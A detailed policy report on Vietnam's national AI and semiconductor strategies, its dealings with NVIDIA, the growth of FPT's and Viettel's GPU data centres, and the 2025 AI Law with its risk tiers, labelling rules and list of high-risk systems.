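# Vietnam's AI strategy, its 2025 AI law and its chip ambitions with NVIDIA

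## Vietnam's AI and semiconductor plans, 2021 to 2024

Vietnam, a one-party state of about 100 million people, wants to become a regional centre for artificial intelligence (AI) and to make some of its own computer chips. The government published a national AI strategy in January 2021 and a semiconductor strategy in September 2024. The ruling Communist Party endorsed both aims in a resolution in December 2024, and a year later the legislature passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Law), which took effect on 1 March 2026. Vietnamese companies still buy their most powerful processors from abroad, mainly from the American firm NVIDIA, and foreign firms own the largest chip plants in the country. Much of the policy aims to use Vietnam's position in other countries' supply chains to help Vietnamese organisations gain skills and technology of their own.

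### How Vietnam makes policy

The Party sets the direction through resolutions adopted by the Politburo, its small leading body, and the state turns them into rules. The National Assembly passes laws, and the Government (the cabinet) issues decrees that fill in the details. The Prime Minister issues decisions, which often set out a national strategy and assign tasks to ministries and provinces. Party resolutions are not laws and do not bind companies, but ministers and provincial leaders are Party members and answer to the Party for carrying them out.

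In 2019 the Politburo adopted Resolution 52, on what Vietnamese officials call the Fourth Industrial Revolution. The Government wrote a programme of action for it in April 2020, and the Prime Minister cited that programme in the opening lines of the AI strategy as one of its bases. The only technology statute cited there was a 2008 law on high technologies. Five years later, the Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Chiến lược quốc gia về chuyển đổi số* (2026), a digital transformation strategy, was based on the AI Law and five other recent laws on data and technology, as well as on a Politburo resolution.

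### The 2021 AI strategy

Vietnam issued the strategy as Decision 127/QĐ-TTg on 26 January 2021. Its general aim was to make Vietnam a centre for AI innovation in ASEAN (the Southeast Asian bloc) and in the world by 2030. The numbered targets below come from the science ministry's English edition, *The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence Research, Development and Application Through 2030* (2021).

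| Target | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank in AI research, development and application | Top 5 in ASEAN, top 60 in the world | Top 4 in ASEAN, top 50 in the world |
| "Regionally prestigious" AI brands | 5 | 10 |
| National centres for big data storage and high-performance computing | 1 | 3 |
| National AI innovation centres | 2 | 3 |
| Research and training institutions | 10 upgraded or newly formed | At least 1 in ASEAN's leading 20 |
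| Open data sets for AI work | No number | 50 |

Vietnam started with little AI investment. DG Trésor, the French treasury directorate, put the total from 2016 to 2021 at a reported $47 million, compared with $67 million in the Philippines, $940 million in Indonesia and $4.7 billion in Singapore. The strategy assigned tasks to ten or more ministries, with some overlap. For example, the defence and public security ministries were each ordered to build a national computing centre. The finance ministry was instructed to "balance and arrange funds", but no amount was specified.

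Vietnam met the 2025 ranking target, at least on the most commonly used measure, the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) ranked it 45th of 195 countries and fifth in ASEAN, behind Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and the Philippines and one place ahead of Indonesia. Vietnam had met the global part of the target early. According to figures ASEAN (2024) collected from earlier editions of the index, it ranked 76th in the world in 2020, 62nd in 2021 and 55th in 2022, when it was sixth in ASEAN.

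However, the index measures how well a government can harness AI for the public, which is quite different from "research, development and application", and Oxford Insights changed its method for the 2025 edition. Vietnam's highest score was 88 out of 100 for governance, the best in ASEAN. It scored 47 for development and diffusion, which covers the AI industry and its workforce, and ranked fourth in the bloc. Vietnam therefore also appears to have met the target on this narrower measure, although a score of 47 does not suggest that it is a leader in AI research.

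Vietnam made less progress on its computing target. In December 2025 the state's high-performance computing centre for AI was still a proposal, with a pilot phase due in 2026 and 2027 and a budget of about $310 million, according to VietNamNet (2025). It is unclear whether Vietnam has its five brands, two innovation centres and ten institutions, partly because the strategy did not define a "prestigious" brand. The science ministry began gathering results only in November 2025, when it asked the provinces for reports. Sở Khoa học và Công nghệ Quảng Ngãi (2025), the science department of a province in central Vietnam, compiled its reply from local agencies. These provincial reports do not amount to a public national assessment.

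### Chip production and Vietnam's place in it

AI ambitions of this kind depend on chips, which companies produce in three stages. Engineers first use specialised software to design a chip's circuits. A fabrication plant, or fab, then builds the circuits in hundreds of steps on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, depositing layers of material, printing patterns on them with light and etching away what is not needed. Finally, a packaging and testing plant cuts the wafer into separate chips, mounts each in a protective case with electrical connections, and checks that it works. One company may do all three, but many firms, including NVIDIA, design chips and pay others to make them.

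Fabrication is the most expensive stage. The industry classifies fabs by process node, a label in nanometres that once described a physical length on the chip and now mainly identifies a generation of manufacturing technology. Smaller numbers mean more transistors in the same area. The most advanced fabs in 2024 were producing at 3 nanometres, while cars, appliances and telecoms equipment still use many chips from nodes of 28 nanometres and above. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that train and run large AI models are made at nodes near the most advanced. Most of an AI model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which suits GPUs because they perform thousands of simple calculations at once.

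In 2024 Vietnam's chip industry was strongest in packaging and testing, the last stage of production. Intel had run a packaging and testing plant in Ho Chi Minh City since 2010, and Amkor, another American company, had opened one in the northern province of Bac Ninh in October 2023. Both plants serve worldwide production networks and work on wafers from fabs abroad. Vietnam also had some chip design firms, many of them branches of foreign companies, but no commercial fab.

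### The semiconductor strategy

On 21 September 2024 Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh signed Decision 1018/QĐ-TTg, the *Strategy for development of Vietnam's semiconductor industry through 2030* (2024). It opens with the formula C = SET + 1, where C stands for chips, S for specialised, E for electronics and T for talent. The "+ 1" is Vietnam, as the extra location chip companies want when they spread production beyond one country.

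The S in the formula stands for specialised chips, such as those for sensors, medical devices or telecoms equipment. The planners argued that a latecomer should start with these because they come in great variety and are easier and cheaper to produce than general-purpose processors, which few firms in the world can make. The E stands for electronics, because a chip industry needs local electronics makers to buy its output. The T stands for talent, which is the first step. Vietnam would train engineers for its own plants and for work abroad, use them to attract investment in design, packaging and testing, and move into manufacturing last.

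| By the end of the phase | 2024–2030 | 2030–2040 | 2040–2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design firms | At least 100 | At least 200 | At least 300 |
| Fabs | 1, small | 2 | 3 |
| Packaging and testing plants | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Engineers and graduates | Over 50,000 | Over 100,000 | No number |
| Yearly chip revenue | Over $25 billion | Over $50 billion | Over $100 billion |
| Share of value added in Vietnam | 10–15% | 15–20% | 20–25% |

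If chip revenue reaches $25 billion in 2030 and Vietnam adds 10 to 15 per cent of the value, its contribution will be between $2.5 billion and $3.75 billion. The planners expected foreign firms to keep most of the business for decades. The single planned fab was to be small and serve research, design and production. The state promised special funding for it, and the military-owned telecoms group Viettel later took on the project.

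To attract foreign companies, the government offered a fund to reduce the effect of the global minimum tax, help with electricity and water prices, and faster customs handling. A companion programme issued the same day, Decision 1017, called for at least 50,000 chip engineers and other graduates by 2030, and at least 5,000 people with deep expertise in AI for the chip industry, according to VietnamPlus, the state news agency's site.

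### Resolution 57

Three months later, the Politburo bypassed the ministries and issued the Communist Party of Vietnam's *Resolution 57-NQ/TW 2024 on breakthroughs in the development of science, technology, innovation* (2024), which To Lam, the Party's General Secretary, signed on 22 December 2024. In it, the Politburo wrote that progress had been slow, the legal framework was inadequate, and "strategic and core technologies have not been mastered".

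It set its main targets for 2030. Research and development spending was to reach 2 per cent of GDP, with more than 60 per cent of that coming from outside the state. At least 3 per cent of the state budget was to go to science, technology, innovation and digital transformation, and at least 15 per cent of state science spending to strategic technologies, which include AI and semiconductors. Vietnam was to rank among the world's top 50 countries for digital competitiveness and e-government, and among the top three in Southeast Asia for AI research and development. Decision 127 had aimed for the top four in the region by the same year.

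The Politburo also told officials to accept "risks, venture investment, and time lags" in research. Officials who spend public money on an experiment that fails can be punished for the loss, which makes them afraid to fund uncertain work. The resolution called for pilot schemes under state supervision and for rules sparing firms and individuals from liability when a test of new technology loses money for reasons outside their control. It also told lawmakers to give up the habit of thinking "if it cannot be managed, it should be prohibited".

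This moved ministries more than Decision 127 had, partly because of who was in charge. The semiconductor strategy had a steering committee under the Prime Minister, while To Lam himself chaired the new one. The columnist Hoàng, in *Reorienting national resources for breakthrough development*, read that as a sign of the highest political determination. It also mattered that results would count in officials' yearly evaluations, that the Party's central office would report on progress every six months, and that the Party bodies inside the Government and the National Assembly had orders to get most of the new laws and funding in place during 2025.

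The pace picked up in 2025. The Government revised its action programme on 1 April, and by May officials had drafted a decision to amend the AI strategy, with Resolution 57 as a stated basis (Prime Minister of Vietnam, *Sửa đổi, bổ sung Chiến lược quốc gia về nghiên cứu*, 2025). The National Assembly passed the Digital Technology Industry Law in June and the AI Law in December. Decision 127 had called for a legal framework for AI in 2021, but four years had passed without a law. The resolution was probably not the only cause, since the spread of chatbots after 2022 pushed many governments to legislate.

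Pressure from the top also failed to settle who was responsible for what. Eight months after the resolution, *Vietnam's AI economy potential* (Vu and Luu, 2025) found that many bodies were still involved in the AI strategy and "no one is held accountable". In 2026 Prime Minister Le Minh Hung praised ministries for their progress on the resolution but warned them against superficial action, VietnamPlus reported.

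### The strategy that replaced Decision 127

Decision 127 is no longer in force. On 28 August 2026, Deputy Prime Minister Hồ Quốc Dũng signed Decision 1671/QĐ-TTg, a new national AI strategy to 2030 with a vision to 2045 (State Bank of Vietnam, 2026). The strategy was late, as a ministry had promised to publish it by the end of 2025, according to *Vietnam's AI Push* (2025) by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. The plan for carrying out the AI Law now requires the government to update the strategy every three years, according to LuatVietnam's *In 2026, the National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so the next revision should come by August 2029.

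The new document has 32 targets and 97 tasks. Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam targets ASEAN AI hub status by 2030* (2026) lists the main targets for 2030: an AI economy worth about 6 per cent of GDP, $5 billion a year in AI exports, yearly AI investment of 1 to 1.5 per cent of GDP, and 10,000 highly qualified AI professionals. The top-three ranking comes from Resolution 57, and the goal of ten AI brands dates from 2021. According to Kim Loan's *Gov't approves National AI Strategy* (2026), heads of ministries and provinces now answer to the Prime Minister for their results. This partly addresses Vu and Luu's complaint.

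### Ambition and means

Supporters of this style of planning can point to the measures that followed each target. The goal of 50,000 chip engineers came with a training programme the same day, and the government approved a national AI workforce programme in August 2026, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *National programme on AI human resources development approved* (2026). A state news agency article in the People's Army Newspaper credited the first 18 months of Resolution 57 with shifting company investment from foreign AI models towards domestic ones. State media have an incentive to report success, but the laws and programmes exist, and a target is harder to ignore when an official must report on it twice a year.

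The case against these plans is that the state is good at what it can do by decree, but most of the targets need something else. The clearest shortage is of skilled people. Vu and Luu reported that Vietnam produces about 60,000 information technology graduates a year, of whom about 1,000 have deep AI training and fewer than 300 count as experts. VnEconomy (2025) counted around 300 AI researchers with doctorates in Vietnam. New courses will not fix this quickly because the universities have weak laboratories and little computing power, a problem VietnamPlus described.

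Electricity is another constraint. VietNamNet reported that Vietnam had 51 megawatts of AI computing capacity in 2024. A science ministry official named the lack of high-capacity power supply as one of three national obstacles. The 2026 strategy calls for about 500 megawatts by 2030, nearly ten times as much, and the planned fab and packaging plants will also need steady power.

Vietnam was spending roughly 0.4 per cent of GDP on research and development at the start of the decade, so the 2 per cent target means a fivefold rise, most of it from companies. UNDP's *Viet Nam Accelerates AI Adoption in the Public Sector* found that a limited state budget and inadequate financial rules made it hard for public bodies to invest in AI. Vu and Luu's figures imply an economy of about $520 billion, so the new goal for AI investment comes to between $5 billion and $8 billion a year. By their count, Vietnam's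 AI start-ups had raised $80 million to $100 million in total.

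## NVIDIA, FPT and the domestic AI industry since 2024

The state cannot pay for these targets alone, so it has courted foreign companies, above all NVIDIA. Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh visited the company's headquarters in September 2023, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came to Hanoi that December. The government and NVIDIA signed an agreement there a year later. NVIDIA has since expanded a research centre in Hanoi, and the Vietnamese groups FPT and Viettel have bought its GPUs and sell time on them.

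### The December 2024 agreement

Vietnam's government and NVIDIA signed an agreement covering a Vietnam Research and Development Center and an AI data centre. Nguyen Chi Dung, the planning and investment minister, signed for the government on 5 December 2024 and Jay Puri, an executive vice president, signed for NVIDIA, according to the Vietnamese Ministry of Science and Technology's *NVIDIA to build AI research and data centres in Viet Nam* (2024).

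NVIDIA's own announcement (2024) described only the research centre. Its staff would develop software and work with start-ups, universities and government agencies to spread the use of AI. Outside researchers and start-ups would be able to use its infrastructure to build applications for health care, education, transport and finance.

Accounts differ on who was to build the data centre. According to the science ministry's page, NVIDIA would develop both facilities, while Reuters' *Nvidia to build AI research, data centres in Vietnam with govt* (2024) described a joint effort with the government. But Thuy Dung's *NVIDIA to establish AI research and development center in Viet Nam* (2024), on the government's news portal, reported that the minister who signed the agreement called it Viettel's data centre, with technology from NVIDIA. An article from The Diplomat, republished by the Vietnamese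 chamber of commerce (VCCI, 2024), described the project as an expansion of a centre Viettel already owned. This version best explains why NVIDIA left the data centre out of its announcement, since Viettel would own the building and NVIDIA would supply the technology.

Neither side published a price, an opening date or a number of jobs. Vietnam's consul general in San Francisco said the research centre would be one of NVIDIA's three world-class AI centres, alongside Santa Clara and Taiwan, according to The Investor's *US tech giant Nvidia to build AI research, data centers in Vietnam*. NVIDIA's announcement does not include that ranking, and the company labelled most of its promises there as forward-looking statements, the standard legal term for plans that may change.

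NVIDIA also announced that it had bought VinBrain, a Hanoi company owned by the conglomerate Vingroup. *Nvidia buys Vingroup's AI subsidiary* (Anh Tu and Luu Quy, 2024) reports that VinBrain made AI software that helps doctors diagnose patients and had supplied 182 hospitals in Vietnam, the United States, India, Australia and elsewhere. The price is undisclosed. Huang called the purchase "the starting point of a major future design center", which suggests that NVIDIA wanted the engineers more than the hospital business. VinBrain announced on its website that it was no longer an independent company (Tri Duc, 2024, *Nvidia acquires AI unit of Vietnamese private giant Vingroup*). By January 2025, its new chairman was NVIDIA's chief tax officer (Tuoi Tre News, 2025, *Nvidia appoints new chairman to Vietnamese AI firm following acquisition from Vingroup*).

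### Delivery by the end of 2026

In VnExpress' *Ván cược AI Việt Nam 'hậu Jensen Huang'* (2026), Marc Knapper, who was US ambassador at the time of the signing, relayed NVIDIA's figures on its Hanoi research centre. The centre grew by about 90 per cent from 2025 to 2026, and its engineers now contribute to NVIDIA's core global programmes. Knapper gave no headcount, so the growth could mean dozens of new engineers or hundreds. He now runs an advisory firm and may have a business interest in good relations between the US and Vietnam.

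On 16 November 2026, four days after Huang left NVIDIA following reports about his private conduct that raised security concerns in Washington, Knapper argued that Vietnam had lost its patron at the top of a company where the largest decisions depended on one man's judgement. He said an interim chief executive might review unfinished commitments, and the AI data centre could slow down. NVIDIA reinstated Huang on 23 November, which removed that worry. Knapper's other concern remains. The affair drew more attention in Congress to the flow of advanced chips into Asia, and Vietnam's AI plans depend on importing them.

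The state of the data centre is less clear. Viettel has a working AI facility with NVIDIA's H200 GPUs at Hoa Lac, outside Hanoi, which fits the description of an existing centre that Viettel would expand. However, Vietnam News Agency's *Hoa Lac 2 becomes first Asia Pacific AI data centre* presented the facility in June 2026 as progress on Resolution 57, without mentioning the agreement with NVIDIA. Five months later, Knapper still described the data centre as an unfinished project.

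In August 2026 NVIDIA made four new proposals to the science minister, Vũ Hải Quân: to help develop a large language model that Vietnam would own, to expand GPU capacity, to train workers and support start-ups, and to connect Vietnamese AI firms with foreign markets, starting with ASEAN. Like the first agreement twenty months earlier, the proposals had no price or timetable. According to Viet Nam News' *Nvidia proposes four strategic areas of cooperation with Việt Nam* (2026), the minister asked his staff to turn them into an action plan with tasks, resources and dates.

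NVIDIA told the minister that Vietnam had 10,000 to 15,000 GPUs, while South Korea, with about half as many people, had 50,000 to 60,000 and planned to reach 200,000 to 250,000 within five years. It recommended a national plan to expand computing capacity. The gap is real, but NVIDIA would gain if Vietnam closed it, because even free, open models have to be trained and run on GPUs.

### FPT's AI Factory

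FPT is an IT services group that earns most of its revenue from foreign clients. In April 2024 it announced a partnership with NVIDIA and a plan to spend $200 million on an "AI factory". This is a data centre full of GPUs, with software for building AI models, which customers use over the internet. In May FPT announced that its first NVIDIA server had arrived (Khánh Vy, 2026, *Mỹ đưa 'báu vật công nghệ mạnh nhất thế giới'*). In November it launched a second AI Factory in Japan and began taking advance orders.

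The two sites have up to 2,000 GPUs between them, according to OpenInfra Foundation's *Meet FPT Smart Cloud*. TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, publishes each system's core count, which can be used to check this figure. The Hanoi site has 142,240 cores, according to TOP500's *FPT AI Factory Vietnam*. A standard server of this type has two 32-core processors and eight H100 GPUs, each counted as 132 cores, for a total of 1,120 cores. The site therefore has 127 servers and 1,016 GPUs. The same method gives 1,016 GPUs for the Japanese site, using TOP500's *FPT AI Factory Japan*, and 856 for the system that Viettel installed in 2026.

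| System | GPU model | Estimated GPUs | Measured speed (petaflops) | World rank, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPT, Inzai, Japan | H200 | 1,016 | 49.9 | 50 |
| FPT, Hanoi | H100 | 1,016 | 46.7 | 53 |
| Viettel AI Platform | H200 | 856 | 40.2 | 60 |

A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. The ranking is only a rough guide to AI capacity, because owners choose whether to submit their machines and the test uses more precise arithmetic than most AI work needs. FPT's Japanese system fell from 36th when it entered the list in June 2025 to 56th in November 2026, which shows how fast the hardware ages. In March 2026 FPT was adding NVIDIA's newer B300 systems.

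The two listed systems in Vietnam have fewer than 1,900 GPUs, at most a fifth of NVIDIA's national estimate. The rest presumably belong to other companies and universities or are in clusters that nobody has submitted to the list, and some may be much less powerful.

FPT counted more than 18,000 users of the AI Factory by March 2026, in fields including health care, IT and finance. These are individual engineers, scientists and business staff, so there are fewer paying companies. One customer is Chimes AI, a Taiwanese start-up that runs a generative AI platform for industry on FPT's machines, according to Báo Đầu tư's *Startup Đài Loan tăng tốc suy luận AI* (2026). In October 2026, FPT and South Korea's NAVER Cloud agreed to develop and sell AI services on the AI Factory, according to Báo Đầu tư's *FPT lập liên minh chiến lược với doanh nghiệp AI Cloud* (2026).

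In an outside test in November 2025, Nanos, Nishball and Patel found that the service's cluster was well configured but its storage system performed poorly (*FPT Cloud*). Slow storage can leave GPUs idle while they wait for data.

### The economics of renting out GPUs

The business appears to be working. FPT's revenue from AI and data analytics rose 55 per cent to VND 2,915 billion (about $112 million) in the first nine months of 2026, according to Phương Vy (2026), in *'Cỗ máy AI' của FPT bắt đầu kiếm ra tiền*. That figure covers the whole group and includes consulting and software as well as GPU rental. The Vietnamese broker SSI reported that the AI Factory had been profitable since the second quarter and was running at over 90 per cent of capacity. The profit is probably modest so far. Another broker said the Vietnamese site had helped to improve margins in FPT's domestic technology business,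 but that entire business made VND 542 billion before tax in those nine months, about 6 per cent of the group's profit.

FPT needs to keep its GPUs rented most of the time because they lose value even when idle. Khánh Vy gave a market price of $300,000 to $500,000 for an eight-GPU H100 server. At $400,000, with a working life of five years and 90 per cent use, the hardware costs about $1.27 per GPU for each hour rented. At 50 per cent use, it costs $2.28. These figures exclude electricity, staff, buildings and interest. FPT's profits also depend partly on how quickly NVIDIA replaces its own products. If newer chips make the H100 hard to rent after three years, the hourly hardware cost is $2.11 even at 90 per cent use.

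NVIDIA does not control electricity costs. In February 2026 FPT, Viettel and three other operators warned that a switch from production to commercial tariffs had raised power costs by more than 50 per cent at some sites, according to The Business Times' *Vietnam's data-centre investment rush faces reality check on power and site constraints* (2026). Viettel and another group, CMC, were still disputing their tariffs with the state utility in September. The industry ministry expected a national power shortfall of about 4,300 megawatts in 2027.

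FPT describes the AI Factory as a "sovereign cloud", one that keeps data and operations under national control. This is useful to a bank or hospital that cannot send its records abroad. But FPT depends on NVIDIA for new GPUs and their software, and on the US government for permission to import the chips. Customers who write programs for NVIDIA's tools would also find it hard to switch to another make of chip. If FPT changed supplier, it would keep its customer relationships and its skill in running a large cluster, but its existing machines would be hard to replace.

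### Viettel's data centres

Viettel has the largest data centre business in Vietnam. It opened a 30-megawatt centre at Hoa Lac in April 2024, which brought its total across 14 sites to 87 megawatts, according to The Investor's *Military-run telco Viettel inaugurates biggest data center in Vietnam*. This is electrical capacity for all kinds of computing, including storage and business software, and only part of it serves AI.

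| Site | Capacity | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Hoa Lac, near Hanoi | 30 MW | Open since April 2024 |
| Tan Phu Trung, Ho Chi Minh City | 140 MW planned | Construction began April 2025, full completion due by 2030 |
| An Khanh, Hanoi | 60 MW planned | Construction began August 2025, opening due by 2026 |

Viettel runs its AI hardware at Hoa Lac. Vietnam News Agency reported more than 100 H200 "server clusters" there, but these are probably single eight-GPU servers, since TOP500's figures imply 107 of them. The Uptime Institute, an American body that certifies data centres, tested the site with the GPUs running, and the cooling system held the temperature at around 27°C even during simulated power cuts. Viettel's engineers managed the certification, including a 120-day assessment, without foreign consultants.

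The larger sites are behind schedule or close to their deadlines. Viettel planned to open the first phase of Tan Phu Trung in early 2026, according to The Hanoi Times' *Viettel builds Vietnam's first hyperscale data center*, but the industry directory Data Center Map still lists it as under construction in *Viettel Tan Phu Trung DC*. An Khanh was due to operate by 2026, according to VGP's *Viettel launches US$1 billion R&D and data center projects in Ha Noi* (2025), and Data Center Map has not recorded an opening there either. Viettel itself also reported practically the same totals in June 2026 as in April 2024, when it had 14 centres, 11,500 racks and 81,000 square metres of floor space.

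National capacity has grown faster, at least on paper. The science ministry counted 41 commercial data centres with a design capacity of 221 megawatts in 2025, according to Báo Đầu tư's *AI đang định hình lại bản đồ trung tâm dữ liệu* (2026). In December 2026 one of its officials cited 42 centres with about 373 megawatts and said that ten were AI data centres, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam now has 10 AI data centres* (2026). One extra centre seems unlikely to have added 152 megawatts. Some operators may have enlarged existing sites, and the newer count may include state facilities excluded from the commercial total, such as the public security ministry's National Data Centre.

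TOP500 lists NVIDIA's GPUs, compiler and mathematics library in Viettel's AI system, along with Intel processors and servers from the Taiwanese company ASUS. Vietnam News Agency described Viettel's cloud service as having "no dependence on any foreign platform". That may be true of the software that manages customers' accounts and virtual machines, but not of the AI system.

### Vietnamese-language models

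Written Vietnamese is awkward for computers to process because it puts spaces between syllables, not between words. *Học sinh*, for example, is one word meaning "pupil". In 2020 researchers at VinAI, a laboratory Vingroup had founded the year before, released PhoBERT, a model trained on 20 gigabytes of Vietnamese text in which software had grouped the syllables into words. It beat the best multilingual model of the time at tasks such as identifying names and parts of speech. PhoBERT could analyse text but not hold a conversation, and people now use general chatbots for much of what it did.

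Vingroup's VinAI showed that a Vietnamese company could build a serious research group. In April 2025 the American chip company Qualcomm bought MovianAI, formerly VinAI's generative AI division. It was the second AI team Vingroup had sold to an American chip company in four months. The two sales suggest that Vietnam can produce researchers whom leading firms want, but they also put the teams' future inventions under foreign ownership.

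More recent Vietnamese models usually build on a foreign one. In 2025 GreenNode, the AI cloud business of the internet company VNG, released GreenMind, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. Building on an existing model is far cheaper than training one from scratch, because the original developer has already paid for most of the computing. The AI Law promises state support for Vietnamese language models and national computing, and NVIDIA's August proposal would add NVIDIA's open models as a starting point.

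There is little evidence that a locally adapted model can match a leading foreign one. In *Evaluating Sovereign Enterprise Language Models with Ontology-Guided Distillation and Contextuality Auditing*, Luong Tuan (2026) adapted a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 40 Vietnamese-language questions about banking, insurance, capital markets and property technology. Both models received a short summary of the relevant terms and rules with each question. An answer passed if it mentioned at least one expected term, and each model gave 36 passing answers.

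The test was very easy. Copying out the question would have passed 26 times, and the scoring ignored whether an answer was correct. GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting and was no longer OpenAI's best model by the time the paper appeared. The test did not include the unadapted Qwen model, so the adaptation may have made no difference. Luong Tuan reported these weaknesses and disclosed a commercial interest as a co-founder of the company developing the model.

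The experiment is more informative about cost. Luong Tuan adapted and ran the model on one Apple computer, without any NVIDIA GPUs, and the final stage of training took about half an hour. A Vietnamese bank that wants a private model for a narrow task may not need a large data centre, though it would still rely on a Chinese model and an American computer.

### Annotation and outsourced work

AI developers also buy human labour to train or test their models. Annotators draw boxes around pedestrians in street images, transcribe speech, mark signs of disease on scans and rank a chatbot's answers. Vietnamese outsourcing companies sell this work to foreign clients alongside software development and data entry. Labour statistics do not normally list annotation as a separate occupation, so it is hard to know how many Vietnamese people do it or what they earn. Conditions depend heavily on the task,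 because doctors who mark tumours have scarce skills and can bargain, while people who draw boxes compete with workers across low-wage countries.

The simpler tasks are also the easiest to automate. Luong Tuan's training data included 357 examples written by GPT-5 and a smaller version of it for a reported $2.98, or less than one cent each, a rate no annotator could live on. Human checking will probably last longer in fields where mistakes have serious consequences and in Vietnamese dialects that foreign models handle badly, but this is a smaller market than bulk labelling.

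Critics argue that Vietnam supplies labour and customers while foreign firms keep the valuable part. Dang Tung Son, CMC's chief executive, made a similar complaint in December 2026, when he said that tens of millions of Vietnamese use AI every day but much of the value goes to foreign organisations. He wants more domestic AI products and intellectual property, which would also benefit CMC.

The opposing argument is that service work teaches skills a country can later use for itself. FPT built its AI business on years of work for foreign clients, and Viettel's engineers can now run and certify a GPU data centre themselves. NVIDIA's Hanoi staff reportedly work on its main products. The argument is convincing for engineers, who learn how whole systems fit together, but much weaker for annotators, who usually see one image or sentence at a time and learn little about the model they help train.

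The sales of VinBrain to NVIDIA and MovianAI to Qualcomm could prove worthwhile for Vietnam if some of the buyers' Vietnamese engineers eventually start companies or teach. If the engineers stay with the buyers or move abroad, the country will have gained well-paid jobs and tax revenue but few products of its own.

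## The 2025 AI law and its enforcement rules

Vietnam's first AI rules were part of the Digital Technology Industry Law, which was meant to help technology companies such as FPT and Viettel grow. The National Assembly passed it in June 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the law covers preferences in public procurement, technical standards, supervised trials of new products, semiconductors, AI and digital assets. Companies that design, make, package or test chips, or that build AI data centres, qualify for the highest level of investment incentives, including tax and land concessions.

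*Vietnam's first standalone AI law*, by Le and Do, describes the chapter on AI as a framework of principles and notes that a draft law to replace it appeared within three months. Rules on accidents, inspections and compensation did not fit well in a law about industrial support, and Resolution 57 had put officials under pressure to finish new technology laws by the end of 2025. Officials could also draw on the European Union's AI Act, the source of many of the AI Law's concepts according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*.

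The AI Law passed on 10 December 2025 with 429 of 434 votes, or 98.8 per cent. Some reports give 90.7 per cent, which appears to be the share of all deputies, who numbered about 473.

Article 33 of the AI Law repeals the whole AI chapter of the Digital Technology Industry Law and four other provisions, according to the official translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The chapter was therefore in force for only two months. Lawyers have disagreed about this, and Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) wrongly advised that the chapter still applies alongside the AI Law. The rest of the Digital Technology Industry Law remains in force, including the chip incentives.

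### Risk levels and duties

Under the AI Law, a provider must decide which of three risk levels applies to its system before anyone uses it.

| Level | Which systems | Before launch | Official checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Could significantly harm life, health, lawful rights, public interests or national security | Dossier, notice to the science ministry, conformity assessment | Regular inspections |
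| Medium | Could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI | Dossier and notice | Reports, random samples or outside assessments |
| Low | All others | Nothing compulsory | After incidents or complaints, or when necessary |

The deployer keeps the provider's classification unless it changes the system in a way that raises the risk. The deployer and provider must then reclassify the system together. Officials who find a dishonest declaration can order a new classification or suspend the system. Some uses are illegal at any risk level, such as exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people to harm them.

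The Government set out detailed rules for the law in Decree 142, which took effect on 1 May 2026, two months after the law. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) explains that certain office tools, internal systems and creative applications may fall outside the upper two risk levels. The provider's dossier describes the system's purpose, users, main input data and risk controls, but generally not its source code or raw training data. The provider then files a notice on a national portal, which automatically issues an identification code. No official has to approve a medium-risk system in advance.

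Companies with AI systems running before 1 March had to submit a notice and a compliance plan through the portal by the end of June, according to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*. But the portal still had not opened by 5 June, and the ministry had announced no other way to file. The official list of high-risk systems came out only on 30 June, so these companies had to plan without knowing for certain which duties applied to them.

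The labelling rules took effect on 1 May with no grace period, according to VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026). Providers must put a machine-readable mark, such as a digital watermark, in the audio, images and video their systems generate. Deployers must add a clear label when such content imitates a real person or recreates a real event. They must also tell the public when AI-generated text could mislead people about what is authentic.

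After a serious incident, such as a death, major property damage or disruption of essential services, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system. Providers and deployers must send a preliminary report within 72 hours in urgent cases and within five working days in others, and a follow-up report within 15 days.

Conformity assessment applies only to high-risk systems. The assessor checks that the provider manages risks, controls the quality of its data, keeps technical records and logs, and has designed the system so that people can oversee it and intervene. For some systems, an outside body must carry out the assessment and issue a certificate, while for others the provider may assess itself. VCI Legal found in May that it was still unclear which organisations were licensed to certify systems.

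### The list of high-risk systems

The list of high-risk AI systems is a Prime Minister's decision, though Viet Nam News called it a government decree in *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026). Article 13 lets the Prime Minister issue the list, and therefore update it without a new decree. LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) names the Prime Minister as the issuing body. Deputy Prime Minister Hồ Quốc Dũng signed the decision, which took effect on 15 August.

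| Sector | Systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | Highly autonomous vehicles, automatic traffic signals, control of tunnels and bridges |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | Automatic ranking of applicants for government benefits |
| Education | 3 | Automatic grading and ranking, monitoring of learners' behaviour |
| Health care | 2 | Surgical robots |
| Banking | 2 | Automatic credit decisions, large electronic transactions |
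| Court proceedings | 1 | Large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases |

The list is much narrower than the law's definition of high-risk AI. Only listed systems carry the high-risk duties, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Software that rejects job applicants could harm their lawful rights, but employment is not one of the six sectors. Diagnostic software like the kind VinBrain sold to hospitals also appears to be excluded, because the health care entries cover surgery.

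Many entries apply only when a decision is based solely on the AI's output, without meaningful human review. A company could therefore avoid the duties by adding a human reviewer. Much will depend on whether officials consider the review meaningful when the reviewer approves almost everything the system recommends.

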